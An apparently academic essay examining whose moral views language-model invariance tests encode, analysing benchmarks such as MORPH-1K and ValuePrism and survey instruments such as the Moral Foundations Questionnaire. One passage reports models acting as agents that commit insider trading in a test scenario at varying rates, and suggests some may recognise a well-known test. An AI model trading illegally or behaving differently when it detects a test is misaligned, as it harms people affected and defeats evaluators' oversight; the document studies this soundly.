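# Demographic and cultural skew in language-model judgments of moral relevance

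## What an invariance test assumes about relevance

Language models now make moral judgments on a large scale. People ask them about personal dilemmas, and companies use them to decide which posts to take down. Their judgments resemble those of some populations more than others. When this resemblance is systematic, it is a skew, and it can follow nationality, religion, education, politics, age or sex.

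Most work on skew deals with opinions, such as whether divorce is acceptable. Relevance judgments are less familiar and come earlier. They are judgments about which facts of a case should count at all, such as whether a patient's age should affect who gets a transplant. Evaluators of AI systems rely on them when they run an invariance test, in which they change a supposedly irrelevant feature of a case and count any change of verdict as a failure. Increasingly, they have a language model choose or write that feature. If the model's relevance judgments are skewed, some of the failures will be failures only by the standards of the populations whose judgments the model's resemble.

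### One kidney and two patients

In an invented case, a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who match it, A and B. Both are 45 and would gain the same number of years from a transplant. A has waited ten months longer than B. Neither has dependents. An evaluator gives this description to an AI system, the tested model, and asks who should get the kidney. The model answers A.

The evaluator then edits one line, so that three people now depend on B. Everything else stays the same, word for word. This time the model answers B. The verdicts differ, and the evaluator records a failure. (Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a careful evaluator runs each version several times before treating a difference as real.)

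Nobody in this procedure ever said who ought to get the kidney. There is no answer key. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The number of people who depend on a patient should make no difference to who gets the kidney.
2. So the correct verdict, whatever it is, is the same in both versions.
3. The model gave two different verdicts.
4. So at least one of its verdicts was wrong.

The only moral premise here is that dependents should make no difference; the rest is observation and logic. Someone who thinks that three dependents are a reason to favor B, a view found in studies of real kidney allocation, has no reason to call the changed verdict an error. On that view, the model responded sensibly to relevant new information.

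### Where the method comes from

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of the method. They wanted to find mistakes in systems that may outperform every human, where no human can supply the right answer. Their solution was to look at relations between answers. Suppose that whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. A model f is then consistent if, for all inputs,

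P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single counterexample proves that the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but not which one. Invariance is the simple case in which P is the condition that the inputs are close to each other and Q is the condition that the outputs are. The paper places its approach within metamorphic testing, an established software engineering practice of checking whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

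Their chess experiments are convincing because P follows from the rules of chess. On a board without pawns and with no castling possible, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, and compared its evaluations of equivalent boards on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, and no other view of chess could justify those differences.

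The guarantee is already weaker in their legal experiments, where P depends on someone's judgment that a reworded fact means the same as the original. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each of 500 sampled cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then checked whether a classifier changed its prediction. When they reworded the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. They checked the paraphrases by hand but concede that they may have missed some that a reader could interpret differently.

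Their bail experiment instead varied something that is supposed to matter to the decision. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse while keeping the demographic details the same. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A change of verdict is not a failure in itself here, but these changes went in the wrong direction, since few people would argue that an extra felony should help a defendant.

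Chess has rules, and forecasts have to obey the laws of probability. The kidney case has no comparable rules, so whoever writes the test has to decide which details are irrelevant.

### Why developers ask a model what is irrelevant

A large moral test needs thousands of edited cases, and someone must decide that each edit leaves the case morally unchanged. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid comparison with human answers because good human judgments are expensive and slow to collect, and new models arrive faster than anyone can repeat the work. Online survey panels have also filled up with fraudulent and AI-written responses, and they cite estimates that between 30 and 90 percent of responses may be compromised. They also reject using a language model as judge, because the judge would need the ability being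 tested, and they compare this to students marking each other's homework.

Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, consists of 1,000 short moral cases. The team asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to produce noisy versions by adding morally irrelevant details and leaving the relevant structure untouched. They then asked it to add, in a second edit, features that might matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. Three dependents in a kidney case would fit that description. An automatic check confirmed that the first edit had lowered the ratio of moral to non-moral language, and two experts who read 30 of the edited cases agreed almost entirely that the additions were irrelevant.

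People did look at a sample, but the homework objection still applies to the model that writes the details. A model that cannot pick out the relevant features of a case cannot be trusted to add only irrelevant ones. A score based on vocabulary will not show whether "has three children" bears on who should get a kidney. GPT-5.4 was also one of the eight models the team later tested.

Unlike the kidney test, MORPH-1K compares the models' lists of the morally relevant features of each case, and the models give no verdict. Lists for the clean and noisy versions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The models named much the same considerations with and without the noise, although the number of items on their lists often changed. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that produced the same generic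 list every time would score perfectly, and that invariance cannot establish that the list is correct.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares verdicts on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the edits, including changes to trivial details. The researchers chose it because it balanced capability and cost at the scale they needed. Two reviewers audited 100 edited posts. Both found the core conflict intact in every one, and 94 percent passed all the checks.

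### Relevance, direction, weight and verdict

It is easy to run together four things that the kidney case keeps apart. A little arithmetic helps. Suppose that a judge measures every reason in months of waiting and adds the reasons up:

score for B = w × (B's extra dependents) − (A's extra months of waiting)

This judge gives B the kidney if the score is above zero. The score is a sum that depends on dependents and on how long A has waited. The number w is the amount one dependent contributes to that sum, so dependents are relevant if w is not zero. The sign of w gives the direction in which they count, and its size gives their weight.

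Four imaginary judges show how these can differ. In the base case, where nobody has dependents, all four choose A. The table shows their choices when B has three dependents.

| Judge | Worth of one dependent (w) | A has waited 10 months longer | A has waited 5 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | A | A |
| Ben | 2 months | A | B |
| Chika | 4 months | B | B |
| Dov | −2 months | A | A |

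(Dov worries that a parent of three will miss follow-up appointments and lose the organ.)

With a ten-month gap, Ana and Ben agree on the verdict in both versions and would both pass the invariance test. But they disagree about relevance, because Ben thinks dependents count, though less than ten months of waiting. If the gap were five months, Ben would fail, although his moral views would be the same. Dov passes with either gap, and his view of dependents would affect his verdict only in a case that already favored B. Ben and Chika agree that dependents are relevant and in which direction, yet at ten months they pick different patients.

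Passing such a test shows only that the feature did not have enough weight to change the verdict in that particular case. Similarly, a match between a model's verdicts and a population's does not show that they agree about what is relevant, since Ana and Ben would give identical answers in a survey that recorded only verdicts.

Under this scheme, the bail check requires the evaluator to assume only the sign of w, while the invariance test for the kidney requires the much stronger assumption that w is exactly zero. Real moral thinking may not be a simple sum, though. A feature might count only as a tie-breaker, or only when another feature is present, which makes the assumption of zero harder to defend from a handful of cases.

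### Populations, and the surveys that describe them

If people disagree about w, we need to know which people. Much of the research uses the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, used it to describe the people whom psychologists usually study. An analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 had found that 96 percent of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which had 12 percent of the world's population. Henrich (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *WEIRD*, reports that over 90 percent still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. He also warns against treating the label as one end of a scale or one of two categories. Sorting societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is like sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins,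 which groups cobras with robins even though they have little in common.

According to Henrich, people in WEIRD societies pay the most attention to whether someone meant to do harm, while people in some other societies give mental states little or no weight when judging an act. An edit that changed an accident into a deliberate act would therefore alter the whole case for one population and might make almost no difference to another.

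Researchers often compare countries using the World Values Survey, whose eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, on subjects such as trust, national identity, immigration and gender equality. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* describes a joint dataset from the two surveys, with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions interviewed between 2017 and 2022. These data are about attitudes, and a respondent's view of immigration reveals little about which features of a patient should affect an organ transplant.

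Moral foundations theory comes closer. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists proposed that moral judgment everywhere draws on a small set of intuitive concerns, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultures, individuals and political camps within one country differ in how much weight they give each. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives rate all the foundations as important.

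The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the theory's standard instrument, is unusual in including direct questions about relevance. Zakharin and Bates (2021) describe its two halves in *Remapping the foundations of morality*. In 15 items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel", is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other 15, they agree or disagree with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history".

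The relevance items separate some of the four things and blur others. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* quotes an item about whether or not someone "conformed to the traditions of society". A traditionalist and a rebel could both call that extremely relevant, so the item keeps relevance separate from direction. But the response scale blurs relevance with weight. *Future of nature, our future* gives its wording, which runs from "nothing to do with my judgments of right and wrong" up to "one of the most important factors". Only the lowest point plainly states irrelevance, and every point above it measures weight.

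The questionnaire also contains a small assumption about relevance. One item asks whether it matters to moral judgment that someone was good at math. Zakharin and Bates dropped respondents who called this somewhat relevant or more, on the ground that they could not have been paying attention. This is surely true of nearly all of them, but the exclusion works the same way as an invariance test, because the researcher decides what is irrelevant and counts disagreement as error.

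The successor questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has no relevance half. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) say in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that they "decided to drop the relevance format" because those items had lowered the internal consistency of the scales and had confused researchers, some of whom used the relevance half alone. The MFQ-2 has 36 statements, and respondents rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. It also splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what their contribution merits. The redesign was probably worthwhile for measuring moral outlooks across cultures, but losing the relevance items is a drawback for an auditor of invariance tests, because a language model's MFQ-2 scores show what it endorses, and its relevance judgments have to be inferred.

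Results from the older questionnaire also need re-examining, because researchers commonly average its two halves into one score per foundation, as Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak (2023) did in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*. They also note that abstract principles do not always predict what people decide in concrete cases. Some people who say they oppose abortion have helped a friend or relative seeking one. Similarly, someone who rates care highly may or may not think that dependents should count in the allocation of a kidney.

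The older questionnaire may not measure the same thing in different places. The comparative fit index is a common measure of how well the five-foundation model reproduces the pattern of people's answers, and the usual threshold is 0.95. Zakharin and Bates list values of 0.824 for a large American online sample, 0.681 for South Korean students and 0.679 for Swedish students, so the model fits poorly in Western samples too. The problem has more serious consequences outside the West. Atari and colleagues report that the care and fairness scales perform especially badly in most less-WEIRD populations, and that raw scores from Iran and the United States are not comparable because people in the two countries respond to the items in different patterns.

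By contrast, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for the five foundations across 30 societies, both WEIRD and non-WEIRD, although individual items related to the foundations differently across societies. Later authors disagree about which items the study used. Atari and colleagues describe it as a test of the 20-item short form, while Zakharin and Bates list it under the 15 relevance items alone, with a fit of 0.94 in both Western and non-Western countries. If the second description is correct, the relevance half of the questionnaire, which the MFQ-2 discarded, held up better across cultures than the full questionnaire did. However, a model of 15 items in a single format has less to explain, so part of the better fit may come from the format.

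*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures by Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), advises against the old questionnaire for cross-cultural work and recommends the new one, the MFQ-2. It cautions that average purity scores may not be comparable between countries, particularly for Argentina and Chile. The reviewers found only one cross-cultural study of the MFQ-2 on which to base their advice. In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) reanalyzed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and also noted how little validation exists outside WEIRD countries.

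## Finding who decided that a feature is irrelevant

Questionnaires can show that populations disagree about which features are morally relevant, but not whose view a particular test reflects. To find that out, an auditor has to look at how the test was built and identify, for every feature it treats as irrelevant, who wrote the feature, who judged it irrelevant, and who checked that judgment. We call this an audit of origins.

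In the kidney example, one evaluator did all of this. In a large benchmark, the answer to each of the three questions can be a different person or model, and sometimes it is nobody. Writing a feature is separate from judging it irrelevant. If a researcher puts "family" on a list of irrelevant topics and a model then writes "has three children", the researcher made the relevance judgment. A check counts only if the checker judged whether the edit should affect the verdict. Confirming that the edit is well written, or that somebody somewhere might care about it, is not enough.

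### MORPH-1K

Kilov and colleagues, who released MORPH-1K in July 2026, used language models at almost every stage of building it. They began with a dictionary of 3,270 words, each with crowd-sourced scores for how strongly it evokes the five moral foundations. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, grouped the highest-scoring words into 52 themes. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 short cases around one or two themes each. The team discarded 318 cases with too little of the required moral vocabulary and chose 1,000 of the rest, favoring those with the highest scores.

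The clutter that they added to these cases came from three places:

| Clutter | Who wrote it | Who called it irrelevant | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details inside the case | GPT-5.4 | The researchers set the type of detail and GPT-5.4 chose the detail | A word count on every case, two experts on 30 cases |
| A short story placed before the case | An existing database of emotional short texts | The researchers | Human readers, who had rated the stories' emotional tone |
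| An earlier chat placed before the case | Chatbot users and the chatbot | The researchers, who drew chats at random | No check described |

The stories and chats hardly need to be checked for relevance, since an anecdote about a picnic contains no information about the family quarrel in the next paragraph. The added details are riskier to treat as irrelevant because they become part of the case.

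The appendix gives two prompts for adding these details. The first has a blank for a non-moral feature, and the model must add details about that feature at a set point in the story. The second has a blank for further information about the characters, which the model must add unless the story already contains something from a list. Neither prompt requires the model to judge whether the addition matters, so the people who filled in the blanks made the first relevance judgment. An auditor would want to see what they filled in before reading anything GPT-5.4 wrote.

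The appendix also contains a finished example, in which the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its aging members, and Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency instead. In the cluttered version, Anika "works as a nurse", the family hears a clock tick and cups touch the table, and there is "a soft sigh from her mother". The clock and the cups are irrelevant to the moral question, but Anika's job may not be. A nurse has the skills that her aging relatives need, and someone who believes that ability creates obligation would say that Anika owes them more care than an accountant would. Someone else might say that she does enough caring at work. The sigh could mean that the plan hurts her mother. Nobody has surveyed people about Anika, so we don't know how many would object to calling these details irrelevant, but her job looks like a disputed feature.

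The automatic check could not have caught this, because an edit passes whenever it lowers the ratio of moral words to other words. An edit that adds moral words will therefore still pass if it also adds enough other words. For example, if a case has 50 words of each kind and an edit adds 10 moral words and 40 others, the ratio drops from 1 to 60/90, or about 0.67, and the edit passes.

The two experts were a better safeguard, but they read only 3 percent of the cases. Even if they had found no faults in 30 randomly chosen cases, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the share of faulty cases in the benchmark would be almost a tenth. That bound also applies only to faults these two people would have recognized. Kilov and colleagues describe them only as experts, so readers can't tell whose sense of relevance they applied.

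The high similarity between the models' lists with and without the clutter can't show whether the models treated Anika's job as relevant. To measure similarity, the team matched each item on one list with the closest item on the other and averaged the scores. Suppose a list for the cluttered Patel case has 12 items. If eleven have matches at 0.86 and the twelfth, about Anika's nursing skills, has a best match of only 0.60, the average is still 0.84. A model that treated her job as relevant would therefore score almost the same as one that ignored it.

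The measure detects gross failures. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model that the team included as a check, scored at or below the level expected for unrelated cases in several conditions. The measure is less informative about single features. Five of the eight main models listed a significantly different number of items when the details were added. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral shift.

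The MORPH-1K paper presents the absence of a judge model as the main advantage of its design. Judge models agree with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time on general benchmarks, but they also tend to favor longer answers and their own answers. MORPH-1K instead uses a fixed embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and the same two lists always get the same score. This is a real advantage for scoring, but the relevance judgments were already in the cases before scoring began. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also among the tested models. This overlap can distort results, although GPT-5.4 came only sixth in average similarity and so had no obvious advantage from writing the cases.

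The team lists English-only material and "a Western moral-psychological taxonomy" among the study's limitations. They treat moral foundations theory as a framework that others could replace without changing the method. The Patels got their name because the team's prompt asked GPT-5.4 for characters with names from a variety of cultural backgrounds, but the moral content of their problem came from a Western theory, an English word list and models from two American companies.

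### Relevant features among irrelevant ones

Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed testing models on cluttered cases in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). They argue that standard moral cases already show the model much of what is relevant. The writers of these cases leave out distracting facts, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and finish with a forced choice. Readers also expect anything that a writer mentions to be there for a reason. This expectation is a problem for cluttered cases too, because a model that takes an odd detail seriously may be following an ordinary rule of conversation.

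The team gave six models and a group of lay people the same five tasks. The tasks were to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, give reasons, recommend an action, and identify what further information would be useful. Human assessors then compared answers in pairs and picked the better one on each task.

The first experiment used 12 cases from existing datasets and 590 assessors, 69 percent of whom lived in the United States or Canada. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. It scored 0.33 in log-odds relative to the human answers, so an assessor would prefer its answer to a human one about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task.

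For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and asked GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language and insert irrelevant information. An independent expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12. Of the 586 assessors this time, 73 percent lived in the United Kingdom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at identifying features, so assessors would prefer its answer only about 41 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the lay people. Neither GPT-4o, which had edited the cases, nor a group of professional philosophers differed significantly from the lay people.

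GPT-4o chose and wrote the irrelevant details, within its instructions. The philosopher chose among finished cases, which is a different task from confirming that each detail is irrelevant. The published cases also don't label which details are noise. In one, Nguyen, "a gay man", must decide whether to turn off his grandmother's life support. She has blue hair, and the walls of her room are white. In another, Chloe follows the teachings of her local church and must decide whether to tell a close friend that another friend slept with her boyfriend.

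People can ignore the color of a wall without holding a moral view, but ignoring Nguyen's sexual orientation expresses a view about equal treatment that not every population shares. One of Chloe's fellow believers might think that her church's teaching on honesty is the first thing she should consider.

The experiment didn't need labels because the assessors compared whole answers, so which models did badly depended on the assessors' own sense of relevance. Nearly all of them (98 percent in the first experiment and 99 percent in the second) lived in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia. In the second, 51 percent had no religion and 12 people were Muslim. Such a panel might mark down an answer that dwelt on Chloe's faith, which a panel of churchgoers might prefer, but this can't be checked because each experiment had only one panel.

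The assessors didn't always agree with each other either. In the conference version of the first experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) report that an average of 72 percent of assessors sided with the majority on each comparison. This is better than chance, but by less than it may seem, because with roughly eight to twelve assessors per comparison, coin flips would produce an average majority of just over 60 percent.

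Kilov and colleagues conclude that models look worse once they have to find the relevant features for themselves. That may be true, but besides adding details, the second experiment used different stories, different human answers for comparison and a mostly British panel. A cleaner test would show the same assessors the same stories with and without the added details.

### ValuePrism and labels that nobody chose

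ValuePrism is an older and much larger collection of relevance labels, generated by GPT-4. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an AI system that makes moral judgments, and asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. It listed about seven per situation, for a total of 218,000. The team then used the dataset to train Kaleido, a smaller open model, on tasks that included judging whether a given value is relevant to a given situation.

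A model can't learn to judge relevance from relevant examples alone, so the team created irrelevant ones by pairing situations with values that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. One such pair matched making a dinner that nobody else likes with punctuality.

Most of these pairings are probably harmless. But punctuality was labeled irrelevant to the dinner only because it was missing from GPT-4's short list and came up in a random draw. No person or model judged it irrelevant. If GPT-4 often listed family honor for weddings but left it out for quarrels over money, some of the draws would pair family honor with a quarrel over money. Kaleido would then learn that family honor is irrelevant there, regardless of what people in honor-minded societies think.

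Such an error can carry through to a verdict. In one application, Sorensen and colleagues compute an overall verdict V(a) on an action a by adding up the contributions of all the values v that Kaleido generates:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here V(v|a) is the extent to which the value supports or opposes the action, and R(v|a) is the probability that Kaleido assigns to the label "relevant". If R is close to zero, the value has almost no effect on the result. The formula also uses the probability that a value is relevant at all as the value's weight, whereas the kidney case kept relevance and weight separate.

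The standard version of Kaleido, with 3 billion parameters, matched 88 percent of its labels on situations it had not seen in training, but it matched people much less well. Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 annotators about each of some 700 values, rights and duties and compared Kaleido's relevance score with the share who called the item relevant. The correlation was 0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across five model sizes and was lowest for the largest model, which was the best at reproducing the labels. However, the agreement figures imply that annotators called more than 90 percent of the items relevant, which left little variation to predict. The team says that its training objective is closer to predicting what GPT-4 would generate than what a human would find relevant.

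They also report that human annotators found 91 percent of the data to be of high quality. For a tenth of the situations, three crowdworkers reviewed each item, and the figure is the share of items that all three called good. Workers could approve a value they did not hold themselves if they saw how it might matter to somebody else. That standard is sensible for a dataset about pluralism, but it is a weak test of relevance.

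The reported 91 percent agreement does little to show which items are doubtful. Individually, the workers approved 97 percent of the items they saw. If three people each approve 97 percent of items and their objections are independent, all three will approve 0.97³ of them, or 91 percent, which matches the reported figure. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa is often low when nearly every answer is the same, so the low value does not prove that the data are bad. Still, a check like this would not find items that one population accepts and another rejects.

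Cost helps explain why such checks stay small. Generating the whole dataset with GPT-4 cost $1,043.80, and having people check a tenth of it cost $4,680. At that rate, a full human check would have cost about 45 times as much as generating the data.

### The study of 613 annotators

Sorensen and colleagues did more than most to find out whose values they had collected. They recruited 613 people, aiming to include groups that language models have treated unfairly, and showed them 683 values, rights and duties in 100 situations. They asked these annotators whether they agreed with each item and whether a perspective was missing. The annotators agreed 81 percent of the time and reported a missing perspective 30 percent of the time, although many answered "yes" without saying what it was. In an earlier check, crowdworkers suggested a missing item only 0.35 percent of the time.

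After correcting for the number of tests, the team found no significant differences by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education. Before the correction, two of the 32 tests were significant at the usual threshold, with men more likely to report a missing perspective and straight people less likely to.

This is weaker evidence of agreement across populations than it may seem. Every annotator lived in the United States, where the recruitment service operates, so the study can't show whether judgments differ between countries. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and hoped to extend the study abroad. The groups were also small. The appendix lists 45 conservatives, 34 Hispanic people and 5 non-binary people, and its group totals add up to 468 people, not 613.

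Within the United States, liberals agreed with 82.6 percent of the items on average and conservatives with 80.0 percent, with standard errors of 3.8 and 6.0 points. If these errors are right, the true gap would have had to be about 20 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But the errors are probably too large, because they match the formula for a single yes-or-no answer per person, and each annotator gave around 50 answers. With a better calculation, the study might have been able to detect a smaller gap in average agreement.

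But average agreement is the wrong thing to compare, because two groups can each accept 81 percent of the items and reject a different 19 percent. In one example from the appendix, 11 of 14 liberals and none of 3 conservatives agreed that giving rich people's land to the poor may lead to more efficient use of it. In another, 4 of 16 liberals and 8 of 9 conservatives agreed that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility. The gaps are 79 and 64 points in opposite directions, so averaging over the two claims gives 52 percent agreement among liberals and 44 percent among conservatives, which hides most of the disagreement.

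The team picked these claims because they were the most divisive, and one group had only three conservatives, so chance could explain part of the split. The claims show how a null result on averages can coexist with strong disagreement about particular items, and an invariance test depends on those items.

The question also didn't quite measure what an auditor needs to know, because someone can reject the claim about land and still think efficiency is relevant to land reform. Every item the annotators rated came from GPT-4's lists of *relevant* considerations. None of the published checks had people assess the pairings that Kaleido learned to label irrelevant.

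### Changes that hardly anyone would call relevant

Some tests avoid most of these difficulties by changing only details that are irrelevant under every known moral outlook. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) took a published scenario in which an AI agent has a chance to commit insider trading. They varied the names of the company, the AI system, its manager and its software tools, as well as the stock, formatting and wording, and ran each version 300 times.

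Llama 3.3, a Meta model, never traded illegally under some of the company names, but its rate of illegal trading reached 88.7 percent in other versions. The rates for three other models varied by 49 to 71 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally, either because they refuse insider trading however it is described or because they had learned to recognize a well-known test. To get around this problem, the researchers wrote three new scenarios, including a chemical spill and a sales call to a confused elderly customer, and tested nine models on five paraphrases of each. With the stakes held constant, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of one verdict by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario for eight of the nine models. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

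Libert and colleagues chose the changes and called them irrelevant. For a company's name, it hardly matters who the researchers are or where they live. It is less certain that rewording is irrelevant, because a paraphrase can shift emphasis unintentionally, and the researchers describe no independent check of theirs. The changes that were most clearly irrelevant also had the smallest effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was between 0.11 and 0.16 for the stock and for the names of the manager, the AI system and the tools. It was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the company's name and the formatting, and above 0.53 for wording. The researchers suggest that the effect grows with the amount of text that changes, which would explain this order without any shift in meaning.

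Their definition of a coherent policy is also useful for disputed features. A system should give the same verdict as long as the features relevant *to its target* stay the same. The target is whatever specification of good behavior the system is supposed to follow, so relevance depends on who sets it. Any plausible target will make the company's name irrelevant, but reasonable targets could differ on the relevance of Anika's nursing job or a patient's three dependents.

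Changes of the first kind can serve as a control for the second. In the kidney case, the evaluator could also change the hospital's name. If that reverses the verdict as often as adding three dependents does, the tested model is probably unstable, and the dependents may not have affected the verdict. If the verdict changes only with the dependents, the model is responding to them, and whether this is an error depends on who called them irrelevant.

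## Measuring which population a model's judgments resemble

When a language model calls a feature irrelevant, an auditor needs to know which people would agree. Finding out requires relevance judgments of the same features from the model and at least two reference populations, and a numerical measure of how close the judgments are. Small choices of method can change the result by more than real countries differ from one another.

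### How to ask

| Format | What the auditor asks in the kidney case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How relevant is the number of dependents, from 1 (should make no difference) to 5 (extremely relevant)? | The direction in which dependents count, and whether the model acts on its rating |
| Free list | Which facts should affect the decision? | Features that the model thinks relevant but leaves out |
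| Weights summing to 100 | Divide 100 points among waiting time, age and dependents | Importance in absolute terms |
| Paired cases | Who gets the kidney, with and without the dependents? | Features with too little weight to change the verdict |

In free lists, as in ValuePrism, a missing item may only mean that the list was short. Points depend on how many features are listed, so a model might give dependents 20 points on a list of three features and 12 on a list of five without any change in its judgment. Someone who thinks none of the listed features should count can't answer at all.

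Paired cases come closest to an invariance test because they measure relevance by whether the verdict changes. They can miss a reason too weak to change the verdict, which is how Ben passed when the gap in waiting time was ten months. An auditor can detect weaker reasons by shrinking the gap. At one month, three dependents would change the verdict of any judge who values each dependent at more than a third of a month of waiting. But models also contradict themselves most in close cases, so a smaller gap adds noise.

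A model can appear to favor different values depending on which of these formats is used. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) put the same 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models as separate ratings, forced choices and open questions, then ranked ten broad values by how strongly the answers favored them. Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and open answers, and 0.43 between ratings and open answers. Software inferred the values in the open answers, and different scoring programs disagreed, so the scoring explains part of the lower correlations for open answers.

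Every configuration that met the team's reporting criteria also preferred its own earlier answer to the ready-made alternatives, which is a reason not to let a model review its own relevance labels.

Direct ratings are the best starting point for most audits, because auditors can ask people and models the same question and label the lowest point on the scale "irrelevant". They can then use paired cases to check whether the model's verdicts are consistent with its ratings.

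### Whose answer to ask for

An auditor can measure a model's own judgment by asking it whether dependents should count. Asking what people in Egypt would say instead measures what the model has learned about Egyptians, including any stereotypes.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9 percent. The change was in the expected direction but went far beyond the survey result, in which about 31 percent of Russians gave that answer.

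A model role-playing an Egyptian or a Russian may also resemble some Egyptians or Russians more than others. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that cultural personas brought models closer to particular subgroups of a community, and that these subgroups varied between communities and sometimes between models. The personas improved the match on one standard questionnaire, but not consistently in open-ended answers.

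The auditor should choose a question that matches what the model did in the test. If the model was an annotator that had to add irrelevant details, and the instructions named no population, it used its own sense of relevance, so the auditor should measure that. The model's estimate of a population's views matters only if someone plans to use the model as a stand-in for that population.

### Two formulas for closeness

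Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, to compare models with demographic groups. Their opinion alignment score for a single question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of ordered options, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers. If each distribution is pictured as piles of sand on the points of the scale, W is the least total movement, in steps, that turns one set of piles into the other. Its largest possible value is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The team averages the score over all questions and compares refusals separately.

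For GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys, Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance compares two distributions, p and q, with their average, m. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the formula:

JS(p, q) = √( ½ [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)] ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common.

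Suppose a model rates the relevance of dependents on the 1–5 scale and always answers 2. Population A splits evenly between 2 and 3, and population B between 4 and 5. To match A, half of the model's answers have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. To match B, half have to move two steps and half three, so W is 2.5 and the score is 0.375. Two more invented populations, C and D, show where the formulas give different results.

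| Population | Answers | 1 − W/(N − 1) | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half 2, half 3 | 0.875 | 0.442 |
| B | Half 4, half 5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | All 3 | 0.750 | 0 |
| D | Half 2, half 5 | 0.625 | 0.442 |

The second formula ignores how far apart differing answers are. Everyone in C answered one step from the model and everyone in B answered two or three steps away, but both populations score 0. A and D get the same score even though half of D chose the far end of the scale.

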